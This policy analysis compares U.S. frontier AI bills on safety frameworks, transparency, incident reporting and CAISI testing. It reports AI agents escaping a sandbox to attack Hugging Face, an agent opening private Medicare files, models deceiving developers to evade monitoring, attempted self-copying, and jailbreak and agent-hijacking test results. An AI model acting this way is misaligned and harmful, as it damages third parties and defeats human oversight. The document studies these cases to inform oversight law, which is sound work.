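Both texts count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, to stop companies from avoiding the requirements by putting their laboratory in a small subsidiary. However, they define an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent company that owns the laboratory directly. The exclusion is almost certainly unintended, but Congress should fix it because a company with a lot to lose will rely on the literal reading.

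Outsiders may also struggle to tell which private companies meet the tests, since private companies seldom publish full accounts. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring large developers to file a yearly statement with the Commerce Department, which would publish a list of those that had filed. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and a contact person, but filing would not require a safety test. GAAIA has no such register, although New York and Illinois do.

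### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the official to set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to include the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but the official could not adopt that level if it were lower than the current one. Raising the thresholds can only release developers from coverage, although *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the power as calibrated "to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk".

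Cheaper and faster chips are a reason to raise the threshold, because they let more companies pass 10^26 operations in training, and many of their models will be harmless by the standards of the day. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer get the same capability from fewer operations. The bill directs the official to consider both kinds of efficiency but lets the official act on only one.

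Suppose, for illustration, that developers halve the computation they need for a given capability every year. In two years, the third developer could use its 6×10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 2.4×10^26 today. The bill covers today's model but would not cover the equally capable later one. Falling costs would weaken the spending test in the same way, because a company could do equally dangerous work for less than $1 billion. Inflation has the opposite effect, but much more slowly.

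One argument for the one-way rule is that an agency able to lower its own thresholds could extend its authority to small companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and a startup might avoid a promising project for fear of this. Congress could instead address that concern by limiting how far the official may lower the thresholds, or by requiring evidence that smaller models had acquired a dangerous capability, but the bill does neither. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide "whether an increase is warranted".

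GAAIA would also have left changes to Congress, but Congress would have received more advice. Each year from 2028, the head of CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, would have recommended whether to update the main definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. These recommendations could presumably have included lowering a threshold.

### The safety framework

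A safety framework is the developer's own plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have one year from the law's enactment to publish its framework, or 90 days from the day it first qualified as large, whichever came later. The framework must apply to every frontier model the company has and describe how the company does nine things:

1. applies widely accepted standards and best practices for reducing risk;
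2. sets the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic;
3. assesses each model against those thresholds;
4. uses the results to decide whether to release a model, and whether to use it internally;
5. has third parties assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revises the framework, and decides when a change to a model calls for a new transparency report;
7. protects unpublished model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from theft and tampering;
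8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control;
9. makes sure through internal governance that its staff carry out the framework.

A threshold might be a model's ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer would test whether the model has that ability and use the result to decide what to do with the model.

The list never asks developers to describe the safeguards that apply once a model crosses a threshold, though it twice mentions "such mitigation" as if an earlier item had asked for them. The bill defines a framework as including protocols to "mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a plan with no safeguards would probably not qualify. But a developer could describe its tests in detail and its safeguards in one paragraph, and critics could cite little in the list against it. The U.S. House draft of GAAIA has the same omission.

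The developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as publish it. If a company promised in its framework to test every model for a month before release, and then released one after a week of testing, it would break federal law. An outside auditor would check compliance every year.

The company could still change its promises. It would have to review the framework at least once a year, but would update it only if it thought an update appropriate. If it made a significant change, it would have 30 days to publish a justification. A developer could therefore drop its month of testing on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification four weeks later. The transparency report due at release might show that the tests had been short, but readers would still see the old plan. A requirement to publish significant changes before they took effect would solve most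 of this problem.

GAAIA has the same 30-day period and explicitly requires the company to publish the changed framework along with the justification. The FRONTIER Act's provision on significant changes mentions only the justification. The Act's general duty to publish a framework probably covers the new version too, but the rewrite dropped the explicit requirement.

### The transparency report

Each transparency report covers one model. The developer must publish it before or when releasing the model, and again when it changes the model's deployment enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, for example by publishing the weights.

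The report's routine contents are the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on it, and a way to contact the developer. More importantly, the report covers each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. Under the FRONTIER Act, information in the report must also be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare models. For the same purpose, the GAAIA draft would have NIST run a pilot program to create a common template for documenting models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

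The FRONTIER Act requires frontier developers of any size to publish a transparency report. The report must cover the assessments the developer carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers need to have a framework. A smaller company without one could apparently publish a report that contains the date, the languages and an email address, and nothing about catastrophic risk. The pre-revenue laboratory in the earlier example could release a very capable model this way.

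"Release" also has a limited meaning. A developer that gives a model to outsiders mainly to help develop or evaluate it has not deployed it, so early testers can use a model before the public knows anything about its risks. This is sensible, since a safety law should encourage outside testing. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer delay the public report when it deploys a model confidentially for security reasons. For example, it might first give a model that is good at finding software flaws to a few companies that can repair them. The developer would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment began.

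Both texts forbid developers to lie in their transparency reports. The FRONTIER Act forbids a knowingly inaccurate statement or false impression on any subject the report must cover, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. GAAIA's prohibition covered fewer subjects but expressly included false claims about following the framework. Neither prohibition covers the framework itself, but false promises there are still risky because developers must comply with it.

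### Redactions

Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Some redaction is sensible, because a full description of how a model's biological safeguards work could help someone get around them, and some test results could themselves be dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act also allows redactions to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Safety frameworks consist largely of such mechanisms, so a company that read the phrase broadly could redact most of what readers want to know.

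The bill compensates for this by requiring the developer to describe and justify each redaction in the published document, keep the redacted material for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. GAAIA had the first two requirements but not the third, which matters most because an official with the full text can tell whether the developer has hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing result. The Under Secretary could write standards for the justifications but would not have to, and the section on redactions does not explicitly let the official order a passage restored.

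A recent dispute shows how redactions can weaken a published report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave METR's staff extensive access. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes complaints that the public version of the study lacked rigor, largely because Anthropic had redacted so much of the data. METR may have had good grounds for its conclusion, but outside readers had to take much of it on trust. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and neither House text would have required the study, but the same complaint would apply to a mandatory report with similar redactions.

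### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use a new model for months before anyone outside can buy access to it. During that time, the model can write code, run experiments and work with the company's most sensitive systems. The transparency report does not cover this period because developers only have to publish it when they release the model.

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. Every three months, the developer must also send the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, unless the two agree in writing on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

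Suppose a large developer finishes a model in January, starts using it internally and releases it in September. The government might get its first summary in March or April and a second in June or July, while the public would get its first report in September. The developer would not have to tell anyone before it began using the model internally. If the main danger is that a model will escape control or sabotage its developer's systems, the first weeks of use could be the riskiest, and a quarterly summary could come too late.

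GAAIA was stronger than the FRONTIER Act on the published plan but weaker on reports to the government. It required frameworks to include a tenth element, which the FRONTIER Act omits, on how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around an oversight mechanism. But GAAIA only told CAISI to set up a channel for confidential reports about internal use, and set no schedule for submitting them. A good final text would include both the tenth element and the quarterly summaries.

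### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. It mostly happens inside companies, and it worries many safety researchers because the systems could improve faster than people can test and control them.

METR's study estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Hyperdimensional cautions that AI may not be the cause, because Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its capabilities.

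Anthropic disclosed this in a filing for its planned public share offering, because companies selling shares to the public must tell investors about important risks. No AI law required the disclosure. Developers that stay private do not have to file such a document, and any developer can avoid a study like METR's by refusing access.

The disclosure provisions in GAAIA and the original FRONTIER Act do not mention recursive self-improvement. The sections on internal use come closest, but they concern catastrophic risk, which both texts define by casualties and property damage. A developer could automate most of its research and reasonably conclude that faster progress was not in itself a catastrophic risk. It might then omit the automation from its quarterly summary, even though this would be the most important change in the company.

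In October 2026, ARI proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Representative Pat Harrigan (R-NC) co-leads the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government track AI self-improvement through NIST. Representative Whitesides's office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

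Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act is harder to judge because she released a summary and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the revision the least prescriptive of three frontier bills. It describes another of them, the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy, which became a discussion draft in early December, as the first bill to tackle recursive self-improvement directly. This suggests that Trahan's revision would not limit automated research, but it doesn't rule out a duty to disclose it. The SAFE AI Act goes considerably further, since CAISI could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep specified levels of human oversight.

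The usefulness of any disclosure duty would depend heavily on its wording. *Iron Makes Iron* points out that developers have long used AI to improve AI, and argues that the real danger is AI controlling the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. A company could report that AI wrote 90% of its code without revealing much about that danger. It would be more useful for the company to disclose who chooses the experiments, who approves the next training run, and whether anyone reads the AI's work before the company relies on it.

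### What publication can achieve

Once a company publishes its safety framework, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Researchers can check whether a transparency report includes the tests the company promised in its framework. Journalists can compare two companies' thresholds and ask why one is lower. Auditors and prosecutors also have a fixed text to hold the company to.

Outsiders still see only what the company writes about itself. Employees are more likely to know that it skipped a test, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, so an employee could use that channel after a theft of model weights. It is less clear where an employee should report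 that the company has ignored its framework if no incident has occurred.

A more basic problem is that a company can comply fully with a weak plan. The duty to comply may even encourage weak plans, because a developer that promises a month of testing takes on legal risk whenever it is in a hurry, while promising only "appropriate" testing carries very little risk.

A developer's framework might treat biological risk as catastrophic only when a model can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help. If the developer's latest model can't do that but can guide a person with modest training through the steps where most amateurs fail, the developer could test it, truthfully report that it is below the threshold, and release it. The developer would have described everything on the FRONTIER Act's list and complied fully with its own framework.

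The bill addresses this problem by setting minimum requirements for what frameworks must contain. The Under Secretary would issue them as regulations within 180 days of enactment, about six months before the first frameworks were due. The regulations would have to address every item on the list, and the Under Secretary would review them each year. If this power is read broadly, it could stop the developer in the example, because the Under Secretary could require a threshold for models that give substantial help to people with modest training.

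A developer could reasonably argue for a narrower reading. The list covers information about how a company does things but sets almost no standards for how well it must do them, so regulations that "address" the list might only require more detail. Trahan's own office calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow". The drafting also leaves a gap, because the section that creates the duty to publish a framework has its own list of requirements and doesn't mention the regulations, and its fines are for violations of "this section". A developer that ignored a minimum requirement in the regulations could argue that it owed no fine, and a court would have to decide. Congress could close the gap with a few words requiring frameworks to satisfy the regulations.

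Even with that correction, much would depend on the Under Secretary, an appointee of the commerce secretary. An official who preferred industry-led standards could meet the deadline by restating the list and adding a few headings. A licensed body would still judge whether very large developers' plans are adequate. The first hypothetical developer, which spends $700 million a year, would have only an auditor who checks that it follows its plan.

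Fathom, an organization that supports the bill and independent verification, wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools to act upstream" so that it can push companies to fix gaps early. Trahan's revision moves partly in this direction. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still sets no binding federal safety standards, unlike the SAFE AI Act, but it would let the government block dangerous models. The government could then stop the model in the biological example even if the developer fully followed its weak plan.

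## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Both House texts also require every frontier developer they cover to report serious incidents to the government. Officials can block a dangerous model only if they know about it, and they wouldn't learn from a published safety plan that a model broke out of a test last week.

A reporting duty has six parts: the event that triggers it, what the company must know before the deadline starts to run, the deadline, the recipient, the rules on who else may see the report, and the penalty for failing to report. A flaw in one part can make the others less effective. For example, a one-hour deadline would achieve little if the hour began only after the company had finished an investigation with no time limit.

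The White House framework contains no duty to report incidents, and the SANDBOX Act's 72-hour reporting rule applies only to companies that hold a waiver. The two House texts compare as follows.

| Part of the duty | GAAIA | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The developer "discovers" an incident | The developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred |
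| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ordinary recipient | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery, to law enforcement | The same |
| Who else may see the report | Staff with a specific need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | The same |
| Penalty for silence | Civil fine that grows daily | The same |
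| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

### The events that count

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them or copying of them;
2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes;
3. loss of control of a frontier model;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

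*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. This matters because the second kind is almost useless as a warning. It probably requires harm on the scale of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and the government would learn of 50 deaths without a report from the developer.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of GAAIA lists three kinds of reportable incident. It shares the triggers on model weights and loss of control, adds "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", and has no trigger for deception.

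GAAIA's phrase on failed measures is broad. Read literally, it covers every time a user talks a chatbot into answering a question it is supposed to refuse, which happens regularly. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the phrase in July, which spares the government many trivial reports but also loses some serious ones. Suppose a researcher finds that one short prompt switches off all of a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. GAAIA would have required the developer to report this, but the FRONTIER Act apparently would not unless somebody used the answers to cause a catastrophe. Congress could restore the reporting requirement only for failures of safeguards that the developer relies on to control catastrophic risk.

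Neither text defines "loss of control". It could mean only that the developer cannot shut the model down, or it could also include unauthorized actions by a model, even ones an engineer could quickly stop.

The FRONTIER Act is clearer that accidents with unreleased models can count. Its section on state laws refers to loss of control over "a deployed model", but its definition of a critical safety incident omits the word "deployed". The developer must also state in its report whether the incident involved internal use. Accidents during testing can count too, since only the deception trigger has an exception for tests.

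The bill requires reports of theft only when model weights are stolen. Crowell & Moring summarize it as requiring reports of cybersecurity incidents, but the theft of a million customers' conversations alone would not trigger the duty.

### When the clock starts

The most visible change between June and July is the reporting deadline, which went from 15 days to 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that GAAIA's 15-day deadline matched California's law, while New York and Illinois already required reports within 72 hours.

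The change in what starts the clock may matter as much. A company could claim that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigators were certain of the cause, which might take a month. "Reasonable belief" comes earlier. If an engineer finds on Monday morning that someone has copied a file of model weights to an unknown server, the company has good reason to believe a theft has occurred, and its report under the FRONTIER Act would be due on Thursday morning, even if it takes until Friday to rule out a misconfigured backup. Congress used a similar combination of 72 hours and reasonable belief in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, so this kind of burden would not be new.

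The drafters did not apply the new wording to the emergency rule, whose deadline still runs from when the developer "discovers" an incident. In the example, if the stolen model posed an imminent danger to life and "discovery" meant Friday's confirmation, the emergency report would be due on Saturday, two days after the ordinary report. Congress should use the earlier starting point for both deadlines.

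The second problem with the emergency rule is that, read literally, it lets a developer report the most dangerous incidents to the police without ever telling CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI specialists. Both proposals send the 24-hour report to "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", not to CAISI as some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, describe. The ordinary reporting duty doesn't fill the gap, because it applies "except as provided in" the emergency rule. Obernolte and Trahan can't have intended this, and a court might well reject that reading, but replacing "except as provided in" with "in addition to" would settle the question.

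Developers would also have no confidential channel for ordinary reports until the Under Secretary set one up, and the deadline for doing so would be 180 days after enactment.

### Who learns of the incident

The developer has to report only the date, why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary require more by regulation, which GAAIA's list did not expressly allow. Developers can amend a report later, so they can meet the deadline before finishing their investigation.

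Members of the public could use the same channel, but the Under Secretary would have to review only the developers' reports. An employee's report of an incident that the company had hidden could therefore go unread.

Everyone else would learn little about incidents. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about them. Because there are so few frontier developers, removing names will do little to hide which one was involved, and a report vague enough to hide it may be too vague to be of much use.

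Neither text requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. If a company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the company would report to Commerce, and the hospital would depend on somebody choosing to pass the news on. The rule that limits access to staff with a "specific need to know" could delay that if officials read it strictly. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to notify the owner of any system that their model enters without permission, with a short delay if law enforcement asks for one.

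### Other proposals for incident reports

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would designate models capable enough to pose significant risks. Their developers would report dangerous activity to the secretary within seven days of discovering it, and Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

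Moran's bill would require reports of some dangerous capabilities, so a developer might have to file before anything had gone wrong. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which carries his announcement, lists attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI. Reports of that evidence would warn the government about recursive self-improvement, and neither House text provides such a warning.

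The bill would fit reasonably well into a light-touch program because developers would have to tell the government what had happened but could otherwise carry on as before. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, said it would give the government insight into dangerous models "without dictating how companies innovate". Moran also co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* presents the two bills as part of the same response to technology that companies cannot control.

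Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would also extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that the developer should have known about, according to her summary. It would keep deception of the developer as a trigger. A near miss might be an agent trying to copy itself to an outside server and being blocked by a firewall. Under the July bill, the developer could say that it never lost control, although the attempt would be important evidence about the model.

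A "should have known" standard would address companies that don't look for incidents. Under the July wording, a developer with poor monitoring learns of fewer incidents and files fewer reports. Under the revision, it could miss the deadline for reporting an incident it never noticed, if a reasonably careful company would have noticed it. Regulators would then have the difficult but useful task of deciding how much monitoring is reasonable. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that Trahan had not released the full text, so the exact wording of these triggers is still uncertain.

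Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework under which developers would "promptly" report material safety and security incidents. According to Crowell & Moring, her list covers autonomous agents that escape their developer's control, models with dangerous hacking skills, failures of important safeguards, and unsafe recursive self-improvement. It improves on the FRONTIER Act's list by naming agents specifically and by restoring safeguard failures to the list in a more limited form. But because "promptly" sets no deadline, a company that waited three weeks could argue that this was prompt given the complexity of the investigation, and an official would find it hard to prove otherwise.

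### The Hugging Face attack

Two incidents from 2026 show how much depends on the wording of reporting rules. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. According to LawAI (2026), an institute that studies AI law, the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures within a few weeks of one another.

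None of the proposals was law at the time. Under either House text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack if the agents ran on a model above the computing threshold. Agents that leave their sandbox and break into another company are out of control in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's best counterargument would be that its staff could still switch the agents off. That would probably not have been enough under GAAIA, because the sandbox was a safeguard and it failed.

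The FRONTIER Act's deception trigger is less certain to apply. The agents would have had to deceive OpenAI itself, for instance by hiding their activity from its monitoring. Tricking Hugging Face's systems would not count. The conduct would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The trigger could still apply even though the attack happened during an evaluation, unless the evaluation was designed to provoke that kind of deception.

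Counting from July 20, the report would have been due on August 4 under GAAIA and on July 23 under the FRONTIER Act. The count could also start earlier. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would have been July 19 if someone at OpenAI had read Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 and recognized the company's own agents, or July 16 if engineers had seen on July 13 that agents were outside the sandbox. The bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so lawyers could dispute whether a junior engineer's suspicion is enough to start the count.

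A report would probably have helped even though Hugging Face had already told the public, because that disclosure, on July 16, came four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. Officials who know that an AI developer's test is responsible can ask whether the test is still running and whether other companies are using the same setup, instead of looking for a criminal gang. A deadline of August 4 would have been too late for much of this.

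A report can't prevent the first attack. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the incident by seeking new language on containment in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule would govern how a company runs its tests, so it would apply before anything went wrong.

### The Medicare files

In the second incident, on June 18, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites the breach as an example of the risks of underreporting.

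It is much less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report this incident. It involved no frontier model's weights, and opening some files is far from a catastrophe. Unless the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the FRONTIER Act describes, the incident would be reportable under that bill only as a "loss of control". It would qualify if the phrase covers any serious unauthorized action, but almost certainly not if the phrase requires a model that its developer cannot stop. The FRONTIER Act might therefore have required no report, even though its reporting deadline is shorter than GAAIA's. GAAIA would have been more likely to cover the incident, because a safeguard that should have kept the agent out of private records had presumably failed.

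The deadline depends on which day in August OpenAI learned of the access. Under GAAIA, the report would have been due between August 16 and September 15, so a report on September 10 would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after August 26. Under the FRONTIER Act, if it applied, the report would have been due between August 4 and September 3, so a report on September 10 would have been at least a week late.

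Telling Australia would not have satisfied either text, because both name the U.S. Commerce Department as the recipient. OpenAI could also have filed a complete report with the department without telling Australia that its agent had opened the files.

The biggest delay was the six weeks or more between June 18 and the day OpenAI found out. Neither GAAIA nor the July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for noticing an incident, but Trahan's "should have known" standard might. If reasonable monitoring would have caught the access on the day it happened, and the revision keeps the 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on June 21. Proving this would require evidence about what was in OpenAI's logs and how often a careful company would check them.

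| Proposal | Hugging Face attack | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Not reportable without a waiver | Not reportable without a waiver |
| GAAIA | Probably reportable, by August 4 | Probably reportable, by a date from August 16 to September 15 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Probably reportable if Commerce had designated the model, by July 27 | Uncertain; if reportable, by a date from August 8 to September 7 |
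| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably reportable, by July 23 at the latest | Uncertain; if reportable, by a date from August 4 to September 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Probably reportable; the clock might start before July 20 | More likely than under the July text; the clock might start in June |
| Cantwell's framework | Reportable as loss of control over agents, "promptly" | Probably reportable if "material", "promptly" |

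Without a federal reporting duty, American officials may have to rely on foreign regulators to learn about incidents at American companies. LawAI notes that the European Union's AI Act lets EU regulators share incident information with their U.S. counterparts, but LawAI also finds key limitations in the EU's reporting duty.

### Over-reporting, leaks and vague terms

Companies that fear a daily fine may report everything, and officials could miss an important report among hundreds of unimportant ones. GAAIA's trigger for any failed safeguard made this a real danger, and the requirement that CAISI review every developer's report would have made it worse. The danger is much smaller under the FRONTIER Act, because thefts of weights and losses of control should be rare. If they turn out to be common, the government needs to know that too. Trahan's revision would increase the number of reports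 again by including near misses, so it needs a test of seriousness, such as whether the attempt would have led to a critical safety incident if it had succeeded.

Moran's bill handles the volume of reports by having Commerce set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security officials. It also lets a company file a short initial report and supplement it later. This answers the complaint that engineers shouldn't have to write to the government while they are still trying to stop an attack. A few lines within 72 hours would take one person very little time. Anthropic, which would have to file such reports, has proposed that developers report critical safety incidents to the government "soon after they occur".

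The worry about leaks deserves more attention than it has received, because a collection of reports on how thieves stole model weights or how models evaded their monitors would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Both House texts limit access within the government, and Moran's bill has protections for sensitive information. But the FRONTIER Act's explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records, covers only the papers that licensed outside assessors and developers submit under the bill's verification rules, not incident reports. General exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information might protect many of these reports, but a developer could not be sure of that when filing.

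Incident reports could also leak through state attorneys general. If 30 of them opted in, 30 more offices would hold copies, each under its own state's public records law. The Under Secretary may write rules for transmitting the reports securely but doesn't have to. Congress could extend the federal exemption to incident reports and require any state that receives them to protect them equally well. That would be better than excluding the states, because their attorneys general can sue a developer that fails to report an incident when federal officials would rather not sue.

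Fear of leaks can also make reports less useful. A developer that expects a report to reach a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer will have its own lawyers edit it first. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades through a confidential system that gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. The FRONTIER Act offers confidentiality but no such protection, so a company that reported a loss of control would give the government evidence it could use against the company.

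Vague terms are the hardest problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed federal framework, warns that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. Laws often use general words such as "reasonable" and leave regulators to fill in the details. GAAIA would have allowed this, because it gave the commerce secretary general authority to write the regulations needed to carry out its transparency and reporting rules. The FRONTIER Act instead lists the subjects on which the Under Secretary may write regulations, and the meaning of "loss of control" isn't among them.

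Developers can tell that an agent has broken into another organization's computers without a precise metric. Congress could define loss of control to include any case where a model accesses an outside system without authorization or keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it. The first part would cover both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare files incident. It would also cover some minor accidents, such as an agent opening a badly secured web page, so Congress might add a condition that the system held private data or that the agent got past a security control.

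## Voluntary standards and national-security testing by CAISI

Incident reports reach the government after something has gone wrong. Tests can find a dangerous capability earlier, but light-touch proposals let frontier developers decide whether the government may test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department, is the main federal office for such tests.

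### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within NIST. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

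Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute in June 2025. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CIO Dive reported that he still wanted the office to develop voluntary standards, sign agreements with developers and run evaluations with other agencies.

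In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which put CAISI in charge of assessing models for national security risks. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan also told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. It called for evaluations of Chinese models and directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk guidance. The plan did not require developers to let CAISI test their models.

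CAISI has little money for this job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an AP report in La Nación. A company that just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a "large" developer, $1 billion on AI over three years, would spend an average of about 33 times CAISI's budget each year.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job in April 2026 after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still acting director.

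The office now has a third name because Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026, to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name and still describes the office as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. GAAIA and most of the debate in Congress use the older name, CAISI.

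### How a test works

Five developers had agreements with CAISI as of May 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones that month, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. Meta was not among the five, so Tom's Hardware's conclusion that every major American frontier lab was taking part is true only if Meta isn't counted as one.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the new agreements, describes most of the process:

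1. The developer agrees to let CAISI evaluate its models. It is free to refuse.
2. The developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, after release or both. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.
3. Evaluators test capabilities that matter to national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.
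4. Government experts give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. CAISI shares information with the developer, which can use it to improve the model.
5. The developer decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as planned.

Testing a model without its safeguards reveals more about the worst case. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, evaluators learn that the refusal worked, but not how much the model could help someone who got around it. A thorough evaluation tests the model with and without safeguards, to measure both how well they work and how dangerous the model could be if they failed.

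Biological tests are harder to interpret than hacking tests. Evaluators can see whether a model is able to break into a practice network. They can't have it help an amateur make a real pathogen, so they rely on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. A high score is therefore a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help.

### Two published evaluations

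By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but it has published only some of them. In December 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it released a joint evaluation with its British counterpart of OpenAI's o1 model. The American team tested o1 on 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 45% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The test was a useful measure of progress, but there was no agreed score at which a model would be considered too dangerous to release.

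The second evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, evaluators tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models.

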